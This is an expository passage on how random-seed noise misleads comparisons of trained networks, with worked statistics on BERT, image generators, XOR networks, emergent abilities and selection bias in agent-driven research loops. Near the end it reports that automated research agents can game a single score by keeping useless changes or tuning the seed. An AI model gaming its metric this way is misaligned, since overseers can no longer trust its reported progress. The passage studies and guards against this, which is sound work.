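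However, the formula gives only the minimum seed noise to expect. If the recipe sometimes produces a worse network, that variation adds to it. The calculation also shows that 0.15 points was too low for network A, since that figure comes from a test with ten times as many items and a quarter of the error rate. Testing A on four times as many texts would halve its seed noise from this source without changing the training. A σ taken from a paper with a larger test set will usually be too small.

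Independent errors can also make scores vary only so much across seeds, whether or not the networks are calibrated. For an average score *p* on *n* test items, the standard deviation across seeds is at most √(p(1 − p)/n), which is also the standard error of a single score. It reaches this limit when all items are equally hard. If retraining moves scores clearly more than this limit, the trained networks must really differ.

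### Where the trained networks really differ

One of the two exceptions Jordan found is unstable fine-tuning, where fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on a new task. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of the language model BERT 1,000 times each to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. For the smaller model, BERT-base, test scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but the estimated standard deviation on the underlying distribution was 0.21. The best 15% of seeds on one set of examples were 0.09 points better than average on another. For BERT-large, the standard deviations were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so nearly all of the spread came from real differences between the trained models, and test scores could differ by more than 15 points between runs. Rerunning BERT-large and keeping the best model therefore gives a better model, whereas doing so with BERT-base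 mostly selects a seed that happens to suit the validation examples.

The other exception is test data that differ in kind from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs. The standard deviation of true accuracy across runs was 0.034 points on more photographs of the same kind, and 0.257 points on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same objects. On ImageNet-Sketch, any 50 runs would typically include two whose accuracy differed by more than a point. But networks that were good at drawings were no better than others at ObjectNet, another collection of unusual images. Their seeds had produced networks that happened to handle one unfamiliar kind of image well, not networks that were better in general. Jordan had no explanation for why runs differ more on unfamiliar data.

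True accuracy also varies more between runs when training stops early or makes very large updates. After four epochs, its estimated standard deviation was 0.52 points, almost as large as the spread on the test set. Doubling the best learning rate, which sets the size of each update, raised the standard deviation of test-set accuracy only from 0.148 to 0.168 points but multiplied the variance of true accuracy by five. Seed noise on the test set can therefore stay almost the same while training becomes much less stable.

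### Image generators, text classifiers and safety scores

Jordan's main result concerns the accuracy of well-tuned image classifiers on data similar to their training data. Many of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 on other models and measures found real differences between seeds.

Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, trained the same image generator with 25 different seeds and generated ten sets of images from each trained network. They scored each set by FID, which compares the overall statistics of 50,000 generated images with those of real ones (lower is better). The average score had a standard deviation of 0.438 between networks, compared with 0.137 between image sets from the same network, so retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as resampling. An error bar from repeated sampling of one network, which many papers report, leaves out the larger variation from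 retraining.

The extra spread can't come from the draw of generated images, because averaging over ten sets leaves sampling noise of about 0.04, a tenth of the difference between networks. As a control, the team repeated the training 24 times with every seed fixed, so that only rounding differences between the processors remained. The weights still ended up 5 to 6% apart, but the average scores varied by 0.047, about what sampling noise alone would produce. When the team varied one source at a time, the random noise that this kind of generator adds at every training step gave a standard deviation of 0.336, initial weights 0.294 and data order 0.221. If these were separate contributions, they would combine to 0.50, more than the 0.438 that all three produced together, so they overlap here too.

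Larger models and longer training did not remove the spread, which stayed at about 1 to 2% of the average score across four model sizes and training runs of up to two million steps. For the largest model, the best of about 20 seeds scored as well after one million steps as the worst did after two million. Tuning a sampling setting called guidance separately for each network and image set halved the relative spread, but it also reordered the seeds, moving eight of the 25 by at least five places. These results cover one family of generators, one image collection and mainly one measure. Dufour and colleagues also point out that FID can shift on differences too small for anyone to see, so a real difference between two networks may not matter.

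The ratio of 3.2 does not hold in every setting either. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) trains language models on mathematics. Retesting the same saved models gave standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 points on 83 competition problems and 0.7 to 1.2 points on 30 problems, while three independent training runs of its method varied by 0.3 points. Each figure is a rough estimate from only three values, but evaluation noise mattered at least as much as the seed.

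Text classification gave the most extreme results. Yuan and Zobel (2025), in *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks*, trained nine kinds of model with 100 seeds each on up to three tasks: recognising sentiment in financial news, detecting false political statements and answering yes-or-no questions. Older statistical methods hardly varied between seeds, while transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, often varied enormously. The main measure was the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many of a model's positive answers are right with how many of the actual positives it finds. The abstract reports a standard deviation above 0.075 for nine of eleven transformer results, but the paper's tables show eight, with a ninth at 0.073. Researchers in this field have treated differences below 0.02 as evidence of progress.

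They also resampled the test items for one trained version of each model, and the results show how misleading a single run can be. One trained BERT classified 96% of the financial texts correctly, with a standard error of half a point, but the average over 100 seeds was 88%, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. One trained version of another transformer, XLNet, scored 64%, with a standard error of 1.1 points, against an average of 78%. The standard errors were accurate for those two networks but didn't measure how much accuracy varies between runs of the same recipe.

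However, Yuan and Zobel deliberately used common training settings and did not tune each model. Some of these recipes may be unstable, and earlier work on BERT-large reduced the number of failed runs by raising the learning rate gradually at the start and training longer with smaller steps. On the yes-or-no questions, accuracy varied by only 1.6 points for one transformer, T5, but by 10.9 for another, BART. The large spreads are therefore specific to particular combinations of model and settings. They may also come from mixing runs that learn the task with runs that fail, and a standard deviation describes two such separate groups badly.

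Networks can agree closely on one measure and differ widely on another. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten networks to read handwritten digits. Accuracy varied little between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.057 points, partly because training stopped as soon as a network reached 99.4%. They then used a program to try to prove, for each of 100 images, that no small change to the pixels would change the network's answer. At one size of change, the proof succeeded for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points between seeds. Le and Cao also repeated Jordan's split test on two halves of the 100 images and got the opposite result. Seeds that did well on one half also did well on the other, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. For networks that detect frost in images of Mars, the correlations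 were between 0.31 and 0.83, and with ten seeds the lowest of those could easily be due to chance.

Safety scores after fine-tuning are harder to interpret. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on two harmless sets of instructions, with five seeds for each combination. They gave each fine-tuned model 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled, as judged by another language model. In the most extreme case, the share was 73% with one seed and 82% with another. They also tested one fine-tuned model five times, and its score varied enough that a researcher might have interpreted the result differently depending on the test.

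The nine-point gap may not reflect a real difference in safety. With 440 requests and scores near 78%, independent errors alone can give a standard deviation of up to two points. Five such scores would then span nine points or more in a little over 1% of cases. That would be strong evidence of a real difference if the setting had been chosen in advance, but this gap was the largest among 20 combinations of model, data and training length at the same sampling temperature. Comparing scores on two halves of the 440 requests would show whether the higher-scoring models were consistently less safe. The direction of the main effect is much better supported, because fine-tuning made both models fulfil more unsafe requests with every seed and both data sets.

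### Telling an artefact from a real difference

The ceiling on independent errors gives a quick check for any score that counts right and wrong answers. The table compares this ceiling with the spread measured in several of these experiments. For the two BERT models, the table uses 0.5/√n, the highest value the ceiling can take at any accuracy.

| Experiment | Test items | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Most that independent errors can give (points) |
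|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, photographs, 64 epochs | 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Jordan, BERT-base | 1,725 | 0.80 | 1.2 |
| Jordan, BERT-large | 1,725 | 2.24 | 1.2 |
| Yuan and Zobel, T5, yes-or-no questions | 1,635 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Yuan and Zobel, BART, yes-or-no questions | 1,635 | 10.9 | 1.1 |
| Le and Cao, provable robustness, digits | 100 | 28.9 | 5.0 |
| Le and Cao, provable robustness, Mars images | 100 | 4.9 to 11.8 | 4.2 to 5.0 |

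The spreads for BART, BERT-large and the digit readers are far above the ceiling, so those networks really differ. T5's spread is slightly above it, so true differences of about a point are possible. For the Mars images, five of the six standard deviations lie between 4.9 and 6.3 points, and ten runs are too few to distinguish these from the ceiling.

A spread below the ceiling doesn't prove that the networks are equally good, because real test items vary in difficulty, which makes the true contribution of independent errors smaller than the ceiling. To find out whether the networks differ, a researcher needs their answers to individual items, and can then either repeat Jordan's subtraction or split the test in half and check whether the same seeds win on both halves. If the spread is an artefact, more test items will reduce it, and picking the best seed achieves nothing. If the networks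 really differ, the researcher needs more runs to learn about the recipe.

All of these checks need several runs, which the largest models rarely get. *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls reseeding large language models too expensive and instead measures how much the score fluctuates over the last few saved versions of a single run. Those versions share their initial weights and most of their training history, so the method can miss differences like those between the runs of BERT-large. The researcher with one run each of A and B can use the formula to calculate that A's seed noise is at least 1.1 points, but would have to retrain A to learn whether its recipe is as stable as Jordan's photograph classifier or as erratic as BART.

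## Small learning systems and outcomes that split into groups

A network with only nine weights can succeed or fail depending on the seed. In *Backpropagation is Sensitive to Initial Conditions*, Kolen and Pollack (1990) trained one with two inputs, two hidden units and one output (a 2-2-1 network) to compute exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Backpropagation, the standard method for calculating how to adjust each weight, had been widely used for only a few years, and its best-known advocates had written that on many tasks it rarely got stuck in solutions much worse than the best one.

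Kolen and Pollack drew the starting weights at random between −ρ and ρ, and varied ρ from 0.1 to 10, along with two optimiser settings. A run counted as a failure if the network still got any of the four input patterns wrong after 50,000 passes through them. Few runs failed when ρ was 0.5 or below, but the failure rate ranged from 5% to 50% when ρ was between 2 and 4. Optimism about backpropagation was justified for the narrow range of starting weights that people normally used.

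Instead of drawing starting weights at random, they then held seven of the nine weights fixed, varied the other two over a 200 by 200 grid, and trained from all 40,000 starting points. Maps of the results contained smooth regions where every start led to quick success, and regions where successes and failures were interleaved. For an even simpler function, "or", they enlarged one such region until neighbouring starts differed by only 0.000016 in a single weight, and neighbouring starts still led to different networks. When they sorted the trained networks by the signs of their nine weights, they found 37 types.

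### Why near-identical starts end differently

A network with two hidden units can compute exclusive-or with many different sets of weights. For example, one hidden unit can detect that at least one input is on and the other that both are, with the output turning on when only the first unit is active. Swapping the two hidden units changes the weights but not the network's behaviour. Either unit can also detect the opposite of its feature if the weights after it compensate. These changes alone give eight versions of one solution. Training moves the weights from their starting point towards one of these versions, and near the border between two versions, a small change in the starting weights can change which one it reaches. Kolen and Pollack compare training to a body moving among several others under gravity, which may not take a simple path to the one it lands on.

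Later work found equally intricate borders between training that works and training that breaks down. Sohl-Dickstein (2024), in *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, mapped this border for small networks with 16 hidden units and found new detail at every magnification across more than ten powers of ten. In most of these maps, Sohl-Dickstein varied the learning rates and kept the starting weights fixed, but in one he varied the average starting weight. Torkamandi (2025), in *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, found similar borders when varying the learning rates of a transformer with about 96,000 weights trained on Shakespeare.

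Near such a border, a researcher can't tell from the starting weights how a run will end, but can estimate how often runs succeed. Kolen and Pollack recommended that scientists publish their exact starting weights so that others could replicate their results. Publishing the weights makes a run repeatable but doesn't show how often runs succeed.

The prevalence depends strongly on the size of the network. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained 1,000 networks of each of five sizes on exclusive-or:

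| Hidden units | Runs that separated the inputs correctly | Runs that reached zero error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.1% | 17.6% |
| 4 | 78.3% | 55.3% |
| 6 | 92.5% | 76.8% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 98.5% | 92.9% |

Two hidden units are enough to represent the function, but about half of such networks never learn it. The two columns also show how much a success rate depends on the definition of success.

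Frankle and Carbin proposed that larger networks succeed more often because they contain more small subnetworks, any of which might have lucky starting weights, just as holding more lottery tickets improves the chance of winning. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, argue that this explanation is wrong. If the subnetworks succeeded or failed independently, failures would disappear much faster than they do. A network with four hidden units contains six pairs, so if each pair failed independently 50.9% of the time, only 1.7% of runs would fail, compared with the 21.7% in the table. Martinelli and colleagues also took starting weights from which a small network was certain to succeed and added one randomly initialised unit. Only about 65% of the enlarged networks succeeded. They propose instead that extra units give the weights new directions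 to move in, so that training can leave what would have been a dead end in the smaller network.

### What a few runs show when outcomes split

Suppose recipe A learns its task in 60% of runs and recipe B in 40%, and the researcher runs each once. The probabilities of the four possible results are:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 24% | 36% |
| **A fails** | 16% | 24% |

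Nearly half the time, the two runs end the same way and give no reason to prefer either recipe. In 16% of cases, only B, the worse recipe, succeeds, so it looks like the only one that works. When the runs differ, B is the one that succeeds 31% of the time (16/52).

Running each recipe three times doesn't reduce the chance of a misleading result. B has more successes than A in 18% of cases, slightly more often than with one run, because ties are less common. A's chance of coming out ahead rises from 36% to 54%.

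The text classifiers scored 76% and 70%. If the texts fall into two equally common categories, a network that has learned nothing scores about 50%, so both runs succeeded. Both would succeed 24% of the time if A succeeded in 60% of runs and B in 40%, and also 24% of the time if the rates were reversed. The two scores therefore provide no evidence about which of these is true.

A few runs can also miss one of the groups entirely. If an outcome has prevalence *p*, the probability that *n* independent runs all miss it is

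(1 − p)ⁿ

If an outcome, good or bad, occurs in 30% of runs, three runs will all miss it 34% of the time (0.7³). A recipe that collapses in 30% of runs will therefore give three good runs in a row about a third of the time, and a paper that reports those three will probably call the recipe stable. It takes nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a collapse.

### Hundreds of seeds on counting and addition

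Larger language models sometimes have abilities that smaller ones lack. Some researchers think these emergent abilities become learnable at a particular size. Others think many of the sudden jumps in performance come from how researchers score answers. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues point out that both sides usually argue from one training run at each size.

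Researchers trained small transformers of different sizes on two tasks, using 250 seeds per size for counting and 200 for addition. In the counting task, a network received two numbers and had to write out every number from the first to the second. The networks trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60. In the addition task, they trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that handled the longer problems well and one that mostly failed.

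This grouping can produce both the sudden jumps and the smooth rises in the debate. When Zhao and colleagues followed each seed across network sizes on the counting task, using the same data and hyperparameters, seed 93 gave the most sudden jump and seed 205 the smoothest rise. But as they note, a seed produces unrelated starting weights in networks of different sizes, so the line for one seed is close to a series of independent draws. The line jumps when one draw comes from the failing group and the next from the successful one, and it rises smoothly when every draw comes from the same group and that group gradually improves.

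An invented example shows how often this would happen. Suppose that 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90% of runs succeed at five increasing network sizes. If a researcher trains one network of each size, there is a 57% chance that the results show a single clean jump from failure to success, which could come at any of the four steps. There is a 41% chance that a larger network fails after a smaller one succeeded. All five networks succeed about 1% of the time, and the results would then rise smoothly if successful runs improve with size. Zhao and colleagues chose seeds 93 and 205 as the extremes among 250, so their graph shows that both patterns can occur but not that either is typical.

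For addition, the most common score jumped at a certain size, but the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. There was also a real threshold in the number of layers. On the counting task, no one-layer network managed the longer sequences, however wide it was. On addition, successful runs appeared suddenly at three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. A researcher with one run per size would probably have missed those first successes and overestimated the minimum size.

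### Why the groups survive a continuous measure

An all-or-nothing score can make gradual progress look sudden. If a network gets each digit of a 40-digit answer right with probability 0.95, and errors are independent, only 13% of its answers are completely correct. At 0.99, 67% are. A modest spread in digit accuracy could therefore produce a very wide spread in scores.

Zhao and colleagues tested this by replacing accuracy with a measure based on loss, the quantity that training reduces, which is high when the network gave the correct token a low probability. For each test problem they took the highest loss on any token in the answer, then averaged over problems:

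error = average over problems of [ max over tokens of loss(token) ]

This measure has no cut-off between right and wrong, so a small change in the network's probabilities changes it only slightly. The runs on the addition task still formed two groups. On the counting task the failing runs were more spread out but remained a separate hump. The simplest explanation is that some networks have learned a procedure that works on longer problems and others have not.

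The team also tested two existing language models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, with about 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. Training them from scratch many times would have taken too much compute, so the team gave only the last attention layer and the output layer new random weights, then trained the whole model further on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mix, although the appendix gives 20 for the larger model. When 5% of the data was questions, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the runs split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored roughly at the guessing level or better. The larger model had no group near zero at the 10% mix.

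The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the questions. A dip test, which measures how far a set of results is from the nearest distribution with a single hump, gave a probability below 0.1% that one hump would produce a split this clear. But the ordinary training loss of the 80 runs formed one smooth hump, so nobody could have found the two groups by watching it. Most of each model's weights had the same starting values in every run, so the experiment only approximates 80 fully independent training runs.

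### Waiting for the right attention pattern

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a reason for these splits. A transformer contains many attention heads, each of which passes information from some tokens to others. A head's attention pattern is the set of weights that determines how much each token contributes. Some tasks need a sparse pattern, in which nearly all the weight is on a few relevant tokens.

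The team used Pythia, a public collection of language models. It includes ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with many saved versions of each run. One test prompt counted from 1 to 9, then from 1 to 8, and the model had to continue with 9. Some of the smallest models never learned this, while others learned it abruptly at very different points in training. To test whether attention was responsible, they took the first saved version that answered correctly and copied its attention patterns into the version saved just before. Copying the 16 most influential heads recovered most of the jump in the probability of the right answer.

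An artificial task shows why the learning is so abrupt. The input is a row of 16 ones and zeros, and each output depends on whether three particular inputs contain an odd or even number of ones. Exclusive-or is the same problem with two inputs. Any two of the three inputs give no information about the answer, because the third is equally likely to change it or leave it alone. Partial progress therefore barely lowers the loss, which stays flat until the network finds the whole pattern. Networks trained from different seeds found the patterns at different times and in a different order. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the right inputs, the flat stretch disappeared.

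On this account, a failed run may be one that would have succeeded with more training. As a rough model, suppose a run has the same chance of finding the pattern at every step. If training lasts as long as the average time needed to find it, about 63% of runs succeed (1 − 1/e). If a larger network finds the pattern twice as fast on average, about 86% succeed in the same training time (1 − 1/e²). The share of runs that succeed therefore depends on the training length as well as the network.

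Some attention patterns appear at more predictable times. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) studied heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. Across three seeds in each of six settings, the number of updates before these heads appeared typically varied by only 2 to 16%. Baherwani and colleagues also studied simple abilities in models with fewer than a billion weights, and leave open whether more sophisticated abilities work the same way.

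### Means, standard deviations and what to report instead

*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) fine-tunes models that operate a computer screen. In its hardest setting, about 60% of runs scored near 0.80 and 40% near 0.09. For two groups with average scores *a* and *b*, and a share *p* of runs in the first, the mean and the standard deviation (ignoring the spread inside each group) are

mean = p·a + (1 − p)·b

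standard deviation = |a − b| · √( p(1 − p) )

Here the mean is 0.52 and the standard deviation is 0.35. Hardly any run scored close to 0.52, but a reader who saw only "0.52 ± 0.35" would think that most runs were mediocre. A summary of only three runs may be even more misleading, because all three fall in the same group 28% of the time, and the standard deviation then reflects only the small spread within that group.

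The mean also doesn't show whether a change in recipe affected how often runs succeed or how well the successful runs perform. In Zhao and colleagues' counting task, average accuracy fell over part of the range as the networks became wider because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. That problem calls for more reliable training, whereas a decline in the successful runs would call for work on the quality of the solution.

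A report is more informative when it gives the number of successful runs, how well those runs did, and every individual score. *Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Equation Solving* (2026) does much of this for a program that learns to solve equations. In one setting, six of eight runs got past a stage where the others stalled, and those six averaged 0.83, with a range from 0.69 to 0.91. The paper gives means over all runs and over the successful ones. The count also needs an interval, because six successes in eight runs are compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from 35% to 97%.

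Researchers should never report the average of the successful runs alone, since a recipe that works one time in ten could still have an excellent average. They also have to define success first, or they can adjust the definition until their preferred recipe wins. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) trained a language model with eight seeds and counted five as converged, with perplexities (a measure of prediction error) between 19.0 and 19.7. The other three had perplexities of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The paper separated the runs by perplexity alone, before calculating its main results, and still listed all eight. The three failures are far apart from each other, so "five good runs and three bad ones" describes the results better than "two groups".

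Another option is a performance profile, which doesn't require choosing a threshold. *Empirical Reset Pose Curriculum for Multi-Step Manipulation Task* (2026) plots, for every possible score, the share of seeds that reached at least that score. If the seeds split into two groups, the curve is flat between them because no run obtained those scores.

A wide spread in results is not by itself evidence of two groups. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), small agents learned to reach goals on an eight-by-eight grid. Their success rates ranged from about 0.26 to 0.67 across seeds, with no obvious gap between good and bad runs. Proving that a gap is real takes many runs. *Teach it to stop* says that a dip test on ten seeds rejects a single hump, but the test's p-value was 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold. A second statistical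 criterion did favour two groups. *Below the Noise Floor* (2026) trained a small language model to imitate a larger one, with three to six seeds per setting. It claims only that runs split into working and collapsed ones, not how often the collapse happens, which is as much as so few runs can support.

### When more training data makes results less predictable

More data usually makes results steadier, but not always. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to predict numbers, such as demand for rental bikes in Seoul, and to estimate the uncertainty of each prediction. They used training sets of 10 to 2,000 examples, with 50 repetitions at each size, and measured the error of the whole forecast, including the uncertainty estimate.

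For some methods the spread between runs peaked at an intermediate number of training examples. On the Seoul data the peak was at 100 examples, where a single run typically differed from the 50-run average by 94% of that average. On a robot-arm data set it was at 500 examples, with a typical difference of 40%. Measuring seed noise with fewer examples would have greatly underestimated the noise at these peaks. On a third data set, electricity use in the city of Tetouan, the chance that a single run came within 10% of the average was effectively zero at the peak. If the scores had followed a bell curve with the same spread, about one run in ten would have come that close.

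Each repetition also drew a new training set, so these figures combine seed noise with variation between training sets. The peaks appeared mainly in methods that learn their own uncertainty through the usual loss, which divides each squared error by the variance the network predicts. A network can therefore reduce the penalty for a bad prediction by predicting a large variance, which also weakens the pressure to correct the prediction. Changing the loss to counteract this largely removed the irregular pattern, and no such peaks appeared in the team's classification experiments, so the result applies to particular methods rather than to learning from data in general.

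### Do larger systems escape the problem?

On a fixed task, they often do. Wider networks learned exclusive-or more reliably, the larger Qwen model lost its failing group, and larger Pythia models acquired abilities earlier and in more of their runs. Larger models also agree more with each other. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five Pythia runs at each size. For the same piece of text, they measured how far apart two models' probabilities for the next token were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

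KL(p, p′) = Σ p(token) · log [ p(token) / p′(token) ]

The measure of difference between two models is zero when they give identical probabilities. At first the models hardly differed, since they all treated every token as about equally likely. From roughly step 16 to step 256 they became more alike as they learned how common each token is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context in different ways. After that the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest ones never did and ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare words the models ended further apart than they began. All the models improved steadily at predicting text throughout training.

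Increasing a network's size can also split its outcomes into groups. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules equally well. One rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, as English does, and the other moves the first auxiliary. On test sentences where the rules differ, three-layer networks all scored around 70% because they applied neither rule consistently. With six layers, most seeds scored 100% and some scored 0%, because the larger networks applied one rule consistently and the seed determined which one. BERT-large was also far less stable than BERT-base when fine-tuned.

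A model's abilities can vary between runs even when its training loss barely changes. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a language model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of only 0.008 across five runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, using eight seeds, and found that accuracy on many standard tests varied greatly, even when only the starting weights changed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) measured the benefit of training on an artificial language before ordinary text. Across three seeds, the average score on several tests rose by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9.

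These results fit together if "small" means small for the task. A network far too small for a task fails with every seed, and one with plenty of capacity nearly always succeeds. Between these extremes, the outcome can depend on the seed. A larger model still has tasks like this, but they are harder ones. In the Pythia study, all ten of the 410-million-weight models solved the counting prompt, but only seven solved every prompt in a wider set of copying tests. The abilities that attract the most attention in a new model are often ones its predecessors lacked, and whether a model gains these may well depend on the seed. A laboratory that trains only one model at that size can show that such an ability is possible, but not how often other seeds would produce it.

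## How development turns a few runs into a claim

A reader might conclude from 76 and 70 that the researcher should continue with A and drop B. One run of each is often enough for that decision, because she has to pick something and a wrong choice wastes only some of her time. The problem is how she uses the result afterwards.

She starts from recipe A and tries changes to it, such as a lower learning rate or a different dropout rate. She trains each version once and keeps the change if the version scores higher than A's 76. After a month the recipe contains six such changes, and she runs each new experiment on the assumption that the earlier changes were improvements. She never trains B again. Her paper describes the final recipe, reports its best score and explains why its architecture suits short texts. The explanation may be correct, but it adds no evidence that A is better, and she could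 have found an equally good one for B if B had scored 76. The paper presents her tentative choice of A as a finding, although the original comparison still rests on one run of each recipe.

### The best of several noisy scores

*Selection bias* is the overestimate that comes from reporting a result because it was the best of several noisy ones. Suppose the researcher trains ten versions of her network once each, and all ten have the same true mean. Any single score is as likely to be above that mean as below it, but the highest of the ten is almost certainly above it. If the scores are normally distributed, a single run stays below the mean plus σ about 84% of the time, so the best of ten exceeds that level about 82% of the time (1 − 0.841¹⁰).

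The table gives how far, on average, the best of N single runs exceeds the mean when the N recipes are equally good. The last two columns use the minimum seed noise calculated for network A and the spread of the three Greek runs.

| Recipes tried once each | Expected excess of the best | If σ is 1.1 points | If σ is 4.4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85σ | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 1.7 | 6.8 |
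| 100 | 2.5σ | 2.8 | 11.0 |

Most of the inflation in the best score comes from the first few attempts. Going from one recipe to ten adds 1.54σ to the expected best score, and going from ten to a hundred adds only about one σ more.

Selection also makes the 2.8σ threshold for comparing two single runs too low. If A and B are equally good, A beats B by more than 2.8σ in one comparison out of forty. If the researcher tries ten equally good versions of A and compares the best with one run of B, A wins by that margin in about one comparison out of seven. Researchers make this kind of comparison whenever they tune their own method and run the rival method once with default settings.

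Usually the candidates are not equally good, and part of the winner's lead is real. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the recipes' true means. If those means and the noise both follow bell curves, then

expected true lead = s² / (s² + σ²) × measured lead

where both leads are over the average of the candidates. If the recipes differ as much as the seeds do (s = σ), half of the winner's lead is real. If σ is four times *s*, only 6% is.

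Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a version of this formula and test it on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new instructions, and the program chose the one that scored best on a small set of questions. Hu and Tang also scored every candidate on 600 questions not used for selection. The noise was evaluation noise from the choice of questions, not seed noise, but the arithmetic is the same. With 16 questions, the true lead of the winning instruction was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the setting. In a later study, the final score on the 16 questions used for selection was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on unused questions. With 256 questions, it was 1 to 5 points higher.

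### Autoresearch and changes that do nothing

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, in which an AI agent carries out this cycle of trying changes and keeping the ones that help. The agent edits a short program that trains a small language model. It tests each edit with one five-minute training run, then measures the model's loss on text held back from training. If the loss is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise it undoes the edit.

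A loop like this will keep some changes that have no effect. Suppose the agent tries 126 changes, which takes ten and a half hours, and none of them has any effect.

1. The baseline run and the 126 later runs then give 127 independent losses from the same distribution.
2. The agent keeps the first change if its loss is lower than the baseline's. Either of the two is equally likely to be lower, so the probability is 1/2.
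3. It keeps the second change only if its loss is the lowest of three, which has probability 1/3. For change number *k* the probability is 1/(k + 1).
4. The expected number of changes it keeps is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/127 = H₁₂₇ − 1 ≈ 4.4

Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The answer doesn't depend on the size of the seed noise or the shape of its distribution. The agent has only a 1 in 127 chance of keeping nothing. If the noise is normally distributed, the best loss will be about 2.6σ below the true average. A graph of the night's work would show progress in about four steps, although the recipe is no better than at the start.

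The agent accepts useless changes less and less often because each one it accepts leaves a luckier loss to beat. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in, and it also makes the agent reject real improvements that are smaller than the accumulated luck. A large real improvement removes this luck. The agent would have kept it with almost any seed, so its recorded loss is an ordinary draw, and the next useless change again has a 1/2 probability of being accepted. If six large improvements come at regular intervals among 120 useless changes, the agent keeps all six and, on average, 17 or 18 of the useless ones. A successful session can therefore collect more false improvements than an unsuccessful one.

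*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that made training faster. If none of the 700 had any effect, one unbroken sequence would still have kept about six by chance. Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model, which trained 11% faster. This speedup is better evidence than the number of changes, because the agent had chosen them on the smaller model, and 20 changes that did nothing would not on average speed up another one. But testing the changes together doesn't show which of them helped, and Kahn doesn't report how much results varied between seeds for either model. Karpathy also noted that a short learning-rate warm-up looked helpful in one session, but the benefit did not reproduce in another.

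In a later project where many agents shared the work, one agent measured the noise by running 100 seeds. It found a spread of about 0.002 bits per byte, autoresearch's unit of loss, according to a secondary account, besthub.dev's *630‑Line Autoresearch Generates 81 Agents, 2,300 Experiments and Ten Pre‑training Insights*. One of Karpathy's overnight sessions lowered the loss by 0.028. If the 0.002 is a standard deviation and applies to that session, luck alone would account for about 0.005 of the gain, so most of it was real. Many of the individual steps could still be noise, since two single runs have to differ by almost 0.006 to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance.

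The noise is much larger on a slower machine. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, ran a version of autoresearch on a small Apple computer, where the unchanged recipe completes only 20 training steps in five minutes. They renamed a variable from "t_start" to "t_begin", which could not affect the result, and tested the edit 20 times, each time against a new run of the original. The renamed program won 8 times. Rerunning the baseline removes lock-in, but without a required margin the loop accepts about half of all useless changes. When they averaged three runs on each side and required a margin of 0.031 bits per byte, the loop rejected the renamed program in all six tests.

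Some changes to a recipe also change how much results vary between runs. In their measurements, the standard deviation was 0.011 for the unchanged recipe and 0.112 for one with half the batch size and half the depth setting. A loop that keeps the lowest loss favours noisy recipes, because they are more likely to produce an exceptionally low loss. An agent could therefore make training less reliable while its log shows steady improvement.

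An agent can even tune the seed. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026), which describes an automated research system for four-legged robots, warns that loops with a single score are known to improve that score by changing the seed. To make this visible, the system records a prediction and an outcome for every experiment on a card it cannot edit later.

### Weeks spent explaining noise

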